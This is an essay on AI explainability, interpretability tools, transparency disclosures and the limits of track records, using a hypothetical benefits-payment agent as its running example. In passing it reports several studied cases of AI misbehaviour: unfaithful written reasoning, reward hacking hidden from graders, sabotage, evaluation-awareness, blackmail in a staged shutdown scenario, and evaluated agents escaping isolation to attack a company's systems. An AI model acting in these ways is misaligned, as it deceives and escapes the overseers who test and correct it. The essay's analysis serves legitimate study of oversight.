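Explainable AI, a field that grew quickly after the US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme on it in 2016, often explains a model by approximating it with a simpler one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think the field has gone wrong. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the original model computes. If the simpler model were completely faithful, they argue, people could use it to understand the original, which would then no longer be called a black box. They conclude that any explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. They would rather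 have qualified experts check a system's outputs and certify its performance.

The argument shows that such explanations leave something out, but so does every useful explanation. A street map omits nearly everything about a city and can still give the right route. An approximation that holds for the cleaner's claim and others very like it could be good enough for her appeal. The argument's more serious point is that nobody knows when to believe the approximation, and an official who can't tell a reliable approximation from an unreliable one gains little from having one.

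Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is in plain language and comes from the model that makes the decision, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared some written reasoning with the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They gave it a problem that involved finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5, and told it that somebody had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, with 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers traced its internal steps, they found that it had got 0.8 by working backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5.

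When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written working changed to reach the new one. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, the model found 8 and reached the correct answer whatever they suggested. A reader could not tell the genuine working from the invented working by its style. Likewise, if an official had typed "probably over the limit" in the cleaner's file, the agent might produce a tidy calculation with a total over the limit.

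Lindsey and colleagues call their example somewhat artificial, and they had a good idea of what they would find before they looked. The example proves that written reasoning can misstate how it was produced, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Written reasoning can still help people decide what to investigate. If the agent writes that the cleaner earned two months' wages in March, an official can at least check the cleaner's wages for that month.

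### Tracing a calculation through a model

Lindsey and colleagues needed a way to see the model's internal steps to check its written reasoning. A language model contains many neurons, small units that each produce a number as text passes through the model's layers. Reading these numbers directly is not much use, because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

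Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this. It has five main steps:

1. The researchers train a substitute for the neurons. It uses a much larger set of units, called features, and has to reproduce what the neurons do with only a few features active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used up to 30 million features.
2. They look at passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label. A feature that is active on passages about Texas becomes "Texas".
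3. They give the model a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They also include error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
4. They discard the features and connections that matter least, then group similar features by hand. What remains is a diagram of a possible route from the prompt to the answer.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or replace the features in the diagram, and see whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

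The contribution in the third step is a simple product:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

The fifth step is essential because the substitute could reach the same answer by a different route. The largest substitute for a small test model gave the same most likely next word as the original in only 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues left out the words that were easiest for the original to predict, so the match may be better on ordinary text.

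In their main example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". This suggests that the model had not simply memorized a similar sentence. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

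This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step about Texas. That step is only part of the explanation, even for this sentence, because the model was also using a shortcut, which appeared in the diagram as a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

Researchers have also used the method to show that a model can plan ahead, even though it produces one word at a time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

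### How much the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them insight they considered satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and stress that even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The figure of a quarter applies only to these prompts, not to all the work people give to AI. The sentence about Dallas is nine words long, and the researchers were explaining one word of output. But the cleaner's file might contain thousands of words, and the agent takes many steps before it sends the letter. Even short prompts can produce diagrams with millions of connections. Discarding the least important parts typically removes nine-tenths of the features and connection points and loses a fifth of the behaviour the diagram explains. Hundreds of features and connection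 points can still remain, with tens of thousands of connections between them.

The original method also couldn't explain why a model moved information from one part of a text to another, which language models do through a process called attention. The diagrams showed only what information moved. In the cosine example, they couldn't show why the model used the suggested answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to add this explanation to the diagrams.

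Partial tracing can still reveal something important. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that scores answers during training, and had penalized it for mentioning those flaws. One flaw was that the software gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversational format from the same texts. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would start an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

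An office that rewarded its agent for preventing overpayments would find a test like this useful for detecting a hidden habit of refusing untidy claims. But the researchers already knew that this model had a hidden goal and what it was, which an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know.

### Reading words that a model doesn't write

A newer method needs less guesswork about where to look. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal activity into a list of words. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activity affect the model's final layer, now and later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

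word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at one point in the model, J is the average effect of such activity on the final layer, and W is what the model itself uses to convert final-layer activity into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those this activity tends to make the model write at some point, even if it never writes them in this text. Averaging is meant to pick out activity that could lead to a word in many contexts, rather than activity that happens to lead to it once.

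Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example much like the one about Dallas. The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens halfway through its computation, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They made the same kind of swap from "France" to "China" in four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match.

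The patterns the lens covers account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and only a few dozen concepts are present at a time. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing.

One result affects how far people can rely on tests. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never used the affair to blackmail him. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognizing a test. This remains uncertain because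 suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways.

The lens finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it misses many phrases unless researchers extend the method. Its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. Nor does a word alone explain the agent's decision. If "fraud" appeared while the payments agent read the cleaner's bank statements, the word might reflect suspicion of her or just a warning printed on the form. An official would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the refusal went away.

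Anthropic has an interest in showing that people can understand its models, so outside checks are valuable. It invited several, including one from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda reports that his team reproduced the original paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, another company's model. He was less sure about some of the finer details, which might not hold for other models.

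### Full understanding or useful tools

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability research must mature before AI systems become much more powerful. He thought extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Part of his case was that a deceptive model might behave well whenever people test it, and they would then have to examine its internals to detect the deception.

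Other researchers doubt that anyone will work out a whole model in time. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from that goal to more modest ones, such as finding methods that help with a particular safety problem even if they don't explain the whole model. Nanda's expectations for the Jacobian lens are similarly modest. He expects it to be moderately useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, but he also expects many false positives, doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important, and wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation. He adds that basically no existing technique does better.

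The two sides mostly agree on what the tools can do now, but they want them for different jobs. An auditor looking for faults can use a tool that finds only some of them. When a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage its work started writing code, "secretly" appeared in the lens, which would give an auditor good reason to investigate. An official who wants to know that there are no faults needs a tool that rarely misses one, and she could conclude very little from an unremarkable list of words.

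By mid-2026 the results favoured the modest view of what is achievable soon, but Amodei's worry remained. If a model can behave well because it detects that it is being tested, more behavioural tests do little to address that worry, and the tools for examining the model's internals are not yet good enough to address it well.

### Guarantees

Even a fairly good account of how a model works would not let anyone guarantee what it will do next. An official could come close to guaranteeing what the old benefits program would do just by reading it. The program couldn't refuse anyone for an untidy covering letter, because its decision depended only on the month's income.

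Grote and Buchholz explain why a trained model offers nothing like this. Training finds a pattern that fits past examples, and no one can prove in advance that the pattern will give the right answer in a new case. Any guarantee depends on conditions, such as having enough examples and new cases that resemble them. The office might be justified in expecting an error rate near 2.45% as long as claims stay much the same. If large employers switched from monthly to weekly pay, that expectation would no longer be justified, and it might be a while before anyone noticed.

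A guarantee also needs an exact statement of what the agent must or mustn't do, such as "Never refuse anyone under the income limit." "Never refuse a family in real hardship" is not exact enough, because officials disagree about which families are in real hardship.

The office can get firmer assurances from ordinary software around the agent. A payment system could reject any transfer above 2,000, or hold every refusal for two weeks, whatever the agent does. As long as that software has no faults and the agent can't get round it, these limits work even if nobody understands the agent. They reduce the damage from a wrong decision, but the agent can still make one.

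### What companies disclose

The company that built the agent knows things about it that the office doesn't, and could disclose them without new science. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most chatbots and agents run on.

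The latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 indicators. They cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, and what happens after its release. A company's score is the number of indicators on which it discloses enough. Wan and colleagues report an average of 40.69 for the 13 companies, with a very wide spread:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
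| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score suggests that other companies could disclose most of what they withhold. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and design.

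The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, which looks like a collapse after a brief improvement. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators in 2025 and added others, and they scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the average would have been:

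(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 ≈ 49

So the newcomers account for about 8 of the 17 points. Stricter standards may explain some of the rest, but hardly all of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, and that some companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

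Companies that publish their models' parameters can still score poorly. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish theirs, and they averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. The index also doesn't measure how well anybody understands the model. But disclosure would help the office with the easier kinds of understanding. If the developer published what data it used to train the agent and how it tested the agent, officials could see whether the examples included claimants with two employers, and test those claims first.

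## Whether a good record can stand in for understanding

The benefits office could test its payments agent on thousands of claims, find that it rarely makes a serious mistake, and still not know how it reaches its decisions. Some philosophers think a track record, meaning observed success and failure in tests or in use, can be reason enough to rely on a system. Their critics reply that a record leaves out things people need to know, and for the most dangerous decisions, a long enough record may be impossible to collect.

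### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that doctors can rely on an opaque AI system if careful tests show that it is accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, set out his case and similar ones before criticizing them. The argument has four premises:

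1. People may rely on a treatment or an adviser if they have good evidence that it gets the right result often enough in cases like theirs.
2. Tests can supply this evidence even when nobody knows how the treatment or adviser works, as clinical trials do for drugs.
3. Patients already rely on human experts who can't fully explain how they reach their judgments.
4. Tests can supply evidence about an AI system that is at least as good, since it is easier to run a program on thousands of known cases than to do the same with a doctor.

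If all this is true, a hospital may rely on a well-tested system that nobody understands. London adds that refusing to do so harms patients. Suppose an opaque system misses 5 cancers in 100 and a simpler one misses 8. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, a hospital that insists on the simpler system would miss 300 more cases. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that offsets the lost accuracy.

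Wrong explanations have also done harm in medicine. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the plausible and easily understood theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients who had smaller operations survived just as long.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether. It doesn't show that an opaque system is as good as one people can understand when both are available. The comparison also makes AI look slightly better than it should. An aspirin tablet sold today contains the same drug as one sold last year, but a company can update its model overnight, and the trial results are then for an earlier version.

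### What makes a process reliable

The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán has worked out a more detailed version of the argument, called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives true results most of the time. They don't need to see inside the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medical AI. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from four places:

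- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgment of experts in the field

A good track record is only part of the case for trusting a system. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) says that reliability is a tendency to get things right over an appropriate range of cases. He gives the example of a model with an excellent score that nobody should believe, which the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Given one photo from each group, the model could tell which was which about 95% of the time (a score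 of 0.954, where guessing scores 0.5). When Wu and Zhang retrained the model on randomly labelled photos, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorized faces.

Durán objects that no accuracy score could justify believing that a stranger is a criminal because of the curve of his mouth. No scientific knowledge connects mouth shape to criminality, and developers can produce high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully. The labels are also a problem, because they record whom the police caught or suspected.

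This example helps Durán's opponents more than he seems to notice. People can reject the face classifier only because they know that it uses faces and nothing else. If Wu and Zhang had published only its score, the classifier would have looked like a remarkable crime-fighting tool. An official who knows only that the payments agent gets 97.55% of claims right is in much the same position as readers who saw only that score would have been. She needs to know at least roughly what the agent bases its decisions on before she can judge how much to trust its score.

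Durán and Jongsma also object that if a second program explains the first, somebody has to show that the second can be trusted. Afroogh and colleagues make a similar complaint about approximations. The objection doesn't apply to a model with three rules, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma introduce their theory as one that doesn't require transparency, but they eventually add transparency to the list of reliability indicators and call it necessary.

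Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable result can justify a belief without justifying any particular action, so they want humans to weigh what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors who believe the algorithm and put safety first might still act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. If the payments agent stops a household's rent payments by itself, no human weighs that decision. On this account, a good record would justify an official in believing the agent's assessment of a claim, but would not be enough to justify letting it act alone.

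### Whether opaque models are more accurate

In warning about missed cancers, London assumes that the more accurate system is the one nobody understands. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes is equally accurate.

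The longer questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. If the people who fill it in make a typing error in 1% of the answers, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Rudin had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. The researchers' most accurate models were simple ones. On a fixed set of data, different kinds of model varied in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained far more from being able to read a model, find errors in the data, fix them and retrain it.

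She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concedes that this rule would probably keep opaque models out of such decisions almost entirely. The rule is very demanding because a company can report that it looked for such a model and failed, but can hardly prove that none exists.

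Rudin makes her claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and numbers of arrests. The payments agent reads covering letters and writes to employers, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can do this. But the office could split the job between two systems. A language model could extract the dates and amounts from the payslips, and an ordinary program, whose rules people can read and change, could then apply the income limit. An official could check the extracted figures against the payslips in seconds.

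Grote and Buchholz similarly argue that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability often disappears once people specify what a model is for and where they will use it. Either some model is both accurate and interpretable enough, they say, or the evidence clearly favours one option. The organizers of the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry built the conflict into the choices they gave jurors. Jurors who gave up accuracy for an explanation in criminal justice might therefore not have had to give up any.

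### From accurate answers to good results

Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis only if somebody acts on it well. Hatherley and colleagues argue that London overlooks this, and that a less accurate system could leave patients healthier if doctors understand it and therefore use it properly. Suppose that doctors on their own get 80% of diagnoses right. An opaque system gets 95% right, but doctors follow it only half the time, while a simpler one gets 90% right and doctors follow it nine times out of ten. If they ignore good and bad advice equally often, the results are:

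- opaque system: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%
- simpler system: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%

Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they found opaque. They don't report a trial in which a less accurate system made patients healthier, so that benefit remains only a possibility. But they point out that even the most accurate systems lacked evidence of benefits to patients. The argument is also weaker for AI agents that act alone, because there is no doctor to ignore them.

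A system can also be accurate about a different question from the one its users need answered. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model that people could read had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. The most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could read, and the researchers decided not to use it because it might well have learned the same pattern.

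London responds that people should use a model only for the exact decision they have tested it on. That is sensible, but it helps only if somebody notices that predicting deaths and deciding who needs treatment are different tasks. In this case, people noticed because they could read one of the models.

Zittrain's idea of intellectual debt adds a further worry. When people use many systems that work for unknown reasons, the systems affect one another in ways that no test of a single system covers. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon each used a simple program to set the price of a used biology book. One program kept its price at 0.9983 times the other's, which in turn set its own at 1.27059 times the first. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by:

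0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27

The cheaper copy eventually cost more than $1.7 million. Each program did what its owner wanted when the other seller was a person. The payments agent could run into a similar problem if employers start using their own agents to answer its letters.

The office doesn't have to wait until it understands everything. Patients would have lost a great deal if doctors had refused to prescribe aspirin until someone could explain how it worked. But gaps in understanding are easier to manage if people know about them. The office could, for instance, keep a list of the decisions it lets the agent make based on test results alone.

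### One standard for people and machines

The claim that human experts can't explain themselves either is disputed. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. An official who refuses a claim can give reasons, but she may have acted on a hunch and found the reasons afterwards, in good faith. Young (2022) describes a similar argument by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who point out that judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision.

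Zerilli and colleagues therefore want machines to give the kind of explanation people give. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. If an official may say "I refused because I believed her income was over the limit", a similar sentence from the payments agent should be enough.

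Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the demand for more transparent AI is mistaken. Hill rejects the second. There are good reasons to reject it even if the agent is no harder to understand than an official. An official's strange prejudice affects only the claims she handles, and a colleague may notice it, whereas the same prejudice in the agent affects every claim in the city.

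Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. One of these planes, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent the wrong angle to the flight-control software, which then pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. Zerilli and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation, but it is useless for preventing another crash, because investigators needed to know that the design relied on one sensor.

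Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's, so they are more responsible for the algorithm's design. They also mention that people have a right to privacy, which machines lack. They conclude that algorithms should be held to higher standards by default, but they allow exceptions, such as when those standards would block a valuable use of an opaque system.

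The 737 MAX example applies only partly to trained models. Engineers wrote the aircraft's software, so other engineers could find the flaw in its design, whereas people can have every detail of a trained model's design and still not know why it failed. But they can test a model in ways they can't test an official. The office can run the cleaner's claim fifty times with different paydays before the agent decides any real claims. Holding machines to a higher standard is at least partly a demand for this kind of testing.

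The comparison with human experts also leaves out most of the grounds people have for relying on them. A doctor can lose her licence, and her colleagues know the usual ways doctors go wrong. A judge usually has to give reasons, which a higher court can review. Patients and defendants don't rely on a count of past successes alone, and many never see one.

### How good a record the office needs

How reliable the agent must be depends on what is at stake. Suppose it takes an action that is worth B if it succeeds and costs C if it fails, and that not acting is worth nothing either way. If p is the probability of success, acting is worthwhile on average only when:

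p × B > (1 − p) × C

which gives:

p > C / (B + C)

If success and failure matter equally, the agent only has to be right more than half the time. But if it stops payments to people who aren't entitled to them, each correct decision might save 50, while each wrongful one costs a household 50,000 because the family loses its home. The agent must then be right about 99.9% of the time (50,000 / 50,050), which allows roughly one serious failure in 1,000 decisions. If the office also lets the agent edit the payments database, a correct edit might save 50, but a bad one could stop everyone's payments and cost 50 million. That allows only about one failure in a million edits.

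The office also needs evidence that the agent is that good. Suppose it runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / n

If an AI system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The office using the system can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't claim much more than that.

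| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Time to check them at 72 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3,000,000 | 60,000 hours |

The lower standard requires 3,000 trials without a failure, so the office's 10,000 old claims are more than enough, provided that none of the agent's mistakes on them was a wrongful stop. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The higher standard requires 300 times as many claims as the office has. Somebody also has to know the right answer in each trial, and 60,000 hours of checking would keep one official busy for over 30 years.

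A defender of the agent can fairly object that the value of not acting is rarely zero, because an official will decide if the agent doesn't. If officials wrongly stop one payment in 500, an agent that wrongly stops one in 1,000 is an improvement, whatever value the formula gives to acting in general. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Here the office saves 50 each time while the cleaner risks her home, and she may not think the office's saving makes up for that risk.

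### Self-driving cars

Driving is the best-known case in which people have tried to collect a long enough record. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organization RAND, did the calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need this many miles without a death:

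3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't show that such cars were safe before they went on sale.

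Companies have since driven many of those miles while carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported that over 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo did this analysis itself, but the difference is large, and injuries are common enough for 127 million miles to be good evidence about them.

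The same miles are weak evidence about deaths. Even if there had been none, the upper bound would be 3 / 127 million, or about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate. Average American drivers would be involved in about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and would have about a one in four chance of being involved in none. Waymo's record does include deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed someone. If all deaths are counted as failures, this one is included, although the taxi did nothing wrong.

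People could reasonably infer from the fall in serious crashes that deaths will fall too, since the same mistakes tend to cause both. But this inference depends on some understanding of how crashes happen, which the mileage doesn't provide.

### Changed conditions and shared faults

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases will be like the trials. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Waymo's miles come from particular cities and several versions of its software. If Waymo starts driving on snowy roads, or the benefits office installs a new version of its agent, nobody knows how much of the old record still applies.

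Understanding helps most in conditions the record doesn't cover. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can predict what would happen under a heavier load than it has ever carried. If the office knew that the agent added up wages by pay date, it could predict what a change in pay dates would do. With only a record, the office has to wait until the dates change to find out.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the agent handles 30,000 claims a night and has worked for three years without a disaster. This looks like more than 30 million successful trials. But if the office fears a bad update that would ruin a whole night's decisions, each night is only one trial. Three years contain 1,095 nights, so the upper bound on the rate of bad nights is:

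3 / 1,095 ≈ 0.27% a night

Over 365 nights, this comes to one. Three clean years are therefore compatible with one disastrous night a year.

### Parnas and the missile shield

Some systems have to work the first time anyone really uses them. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He gave his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Large programs become dependable only after people have used them and fixed what went wrong. Nobody could test the shield under realistic conditions short of a nuclear war, or know in advance what decoys the enemy would use. An attack would also be over before programmers could repair anything. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, even if it might work.

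Parnas's opponents had serious replies. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed out that the American telephone network was also enormously complex and worked very well. The panel that Parnas had left argued that the shield could consist of many loosely linked battle stations, which engineers could test separately to infer how the whole would perform. Others said that the shield didn't have to be perfect, because an enemy who was unsure of getting through might not attack. When Parnas debated two supporters of the project at MIT in October 1985, Weizenbaum took his side.

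The telephone network is a weak comparison because it carries real calls every day and engineers repair it as they go. Dividing the shield into stations is a better idea, similar to how the benefits office would separate reading payslips from making the decision. But if every station runs the same software, the same unexpected decoy could fool them all. The argument that the shield would deter an enemy may be correct, but it doesn't give the defenders a reason to rely on the shield.

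The office can test most of the payments agent's work on real claims as often as it likes. Parnas's argument applies to the agent only in rare emergencies, such as a flood that makes half the city apply for housing on the same day.

### Systems that recognize a test

A record can also mislead because a system behaves differently when it is being tested. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced the pollution, then let it rise again on the road. More tests of the same kind would have improved the cars' record without revealing the problem.

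Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model may learn to do it in training without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the real test as the more likely test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model will behave differently in one, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done so in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, 3/n is an upper bound only on how often it fails in tests, and the office has learned much less about how often it will fail on real claims.

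Tests of AI agents can go wrong in other ways too. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed to METR to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Counting these agents as 1,200 independent trials would have been badly wrong. The test itself also did the kind of harm that testing is meant to prevent.

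The benefits office can avoid part of the problem by making its test the same as the job. It could send the agent each day's real claims in the usual format and compare the agent's decisions with those of officials, while letting only the officials' decisions take effect. The agent would then have very few signs that it was being tested. This works well for yes-or-no decisions, but less well when the agent writes to an employer or moves money, because the office must either let the action happen or fake the response, and the agent might notice a fake response.

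## What explanations do to people's trust

The cleaner can't tell from the agent's record, even a very good one, whether her own refusal is one of its rare mistakes, but an explanation might help her find out. If the agent gives reasons for each refusal, an official could accept the refusals whose reasons make sense and review the others. Explanations could also make the public trust AI more, as many people hope, without helping anyone spot a mistake. For example, if letters make wrongful refusals as believable as correct ones, people trust the agent more, but their trust is no better matched to what it gets right.

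### Whether explanations raise trust

People seem to trust AI slightly more when it is more explainable. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in explainability are therefore associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). The abstract describes this correlation as moderate, but correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak on the paper's own scale.

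The studies also disagreed with one another much more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlation between studies at 0.009, which implies that about 95% of settings would fall in this range:

0.196 ± 1.96 × √0.009 = 0.01 to 0.38

In some settings, then, explainability makes almost no difference to trust.

I would treat even the average with some caution, because Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies yet describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. A weak positive relationship is plausible, but I wouldn't rely on the estimate to two decimal places.

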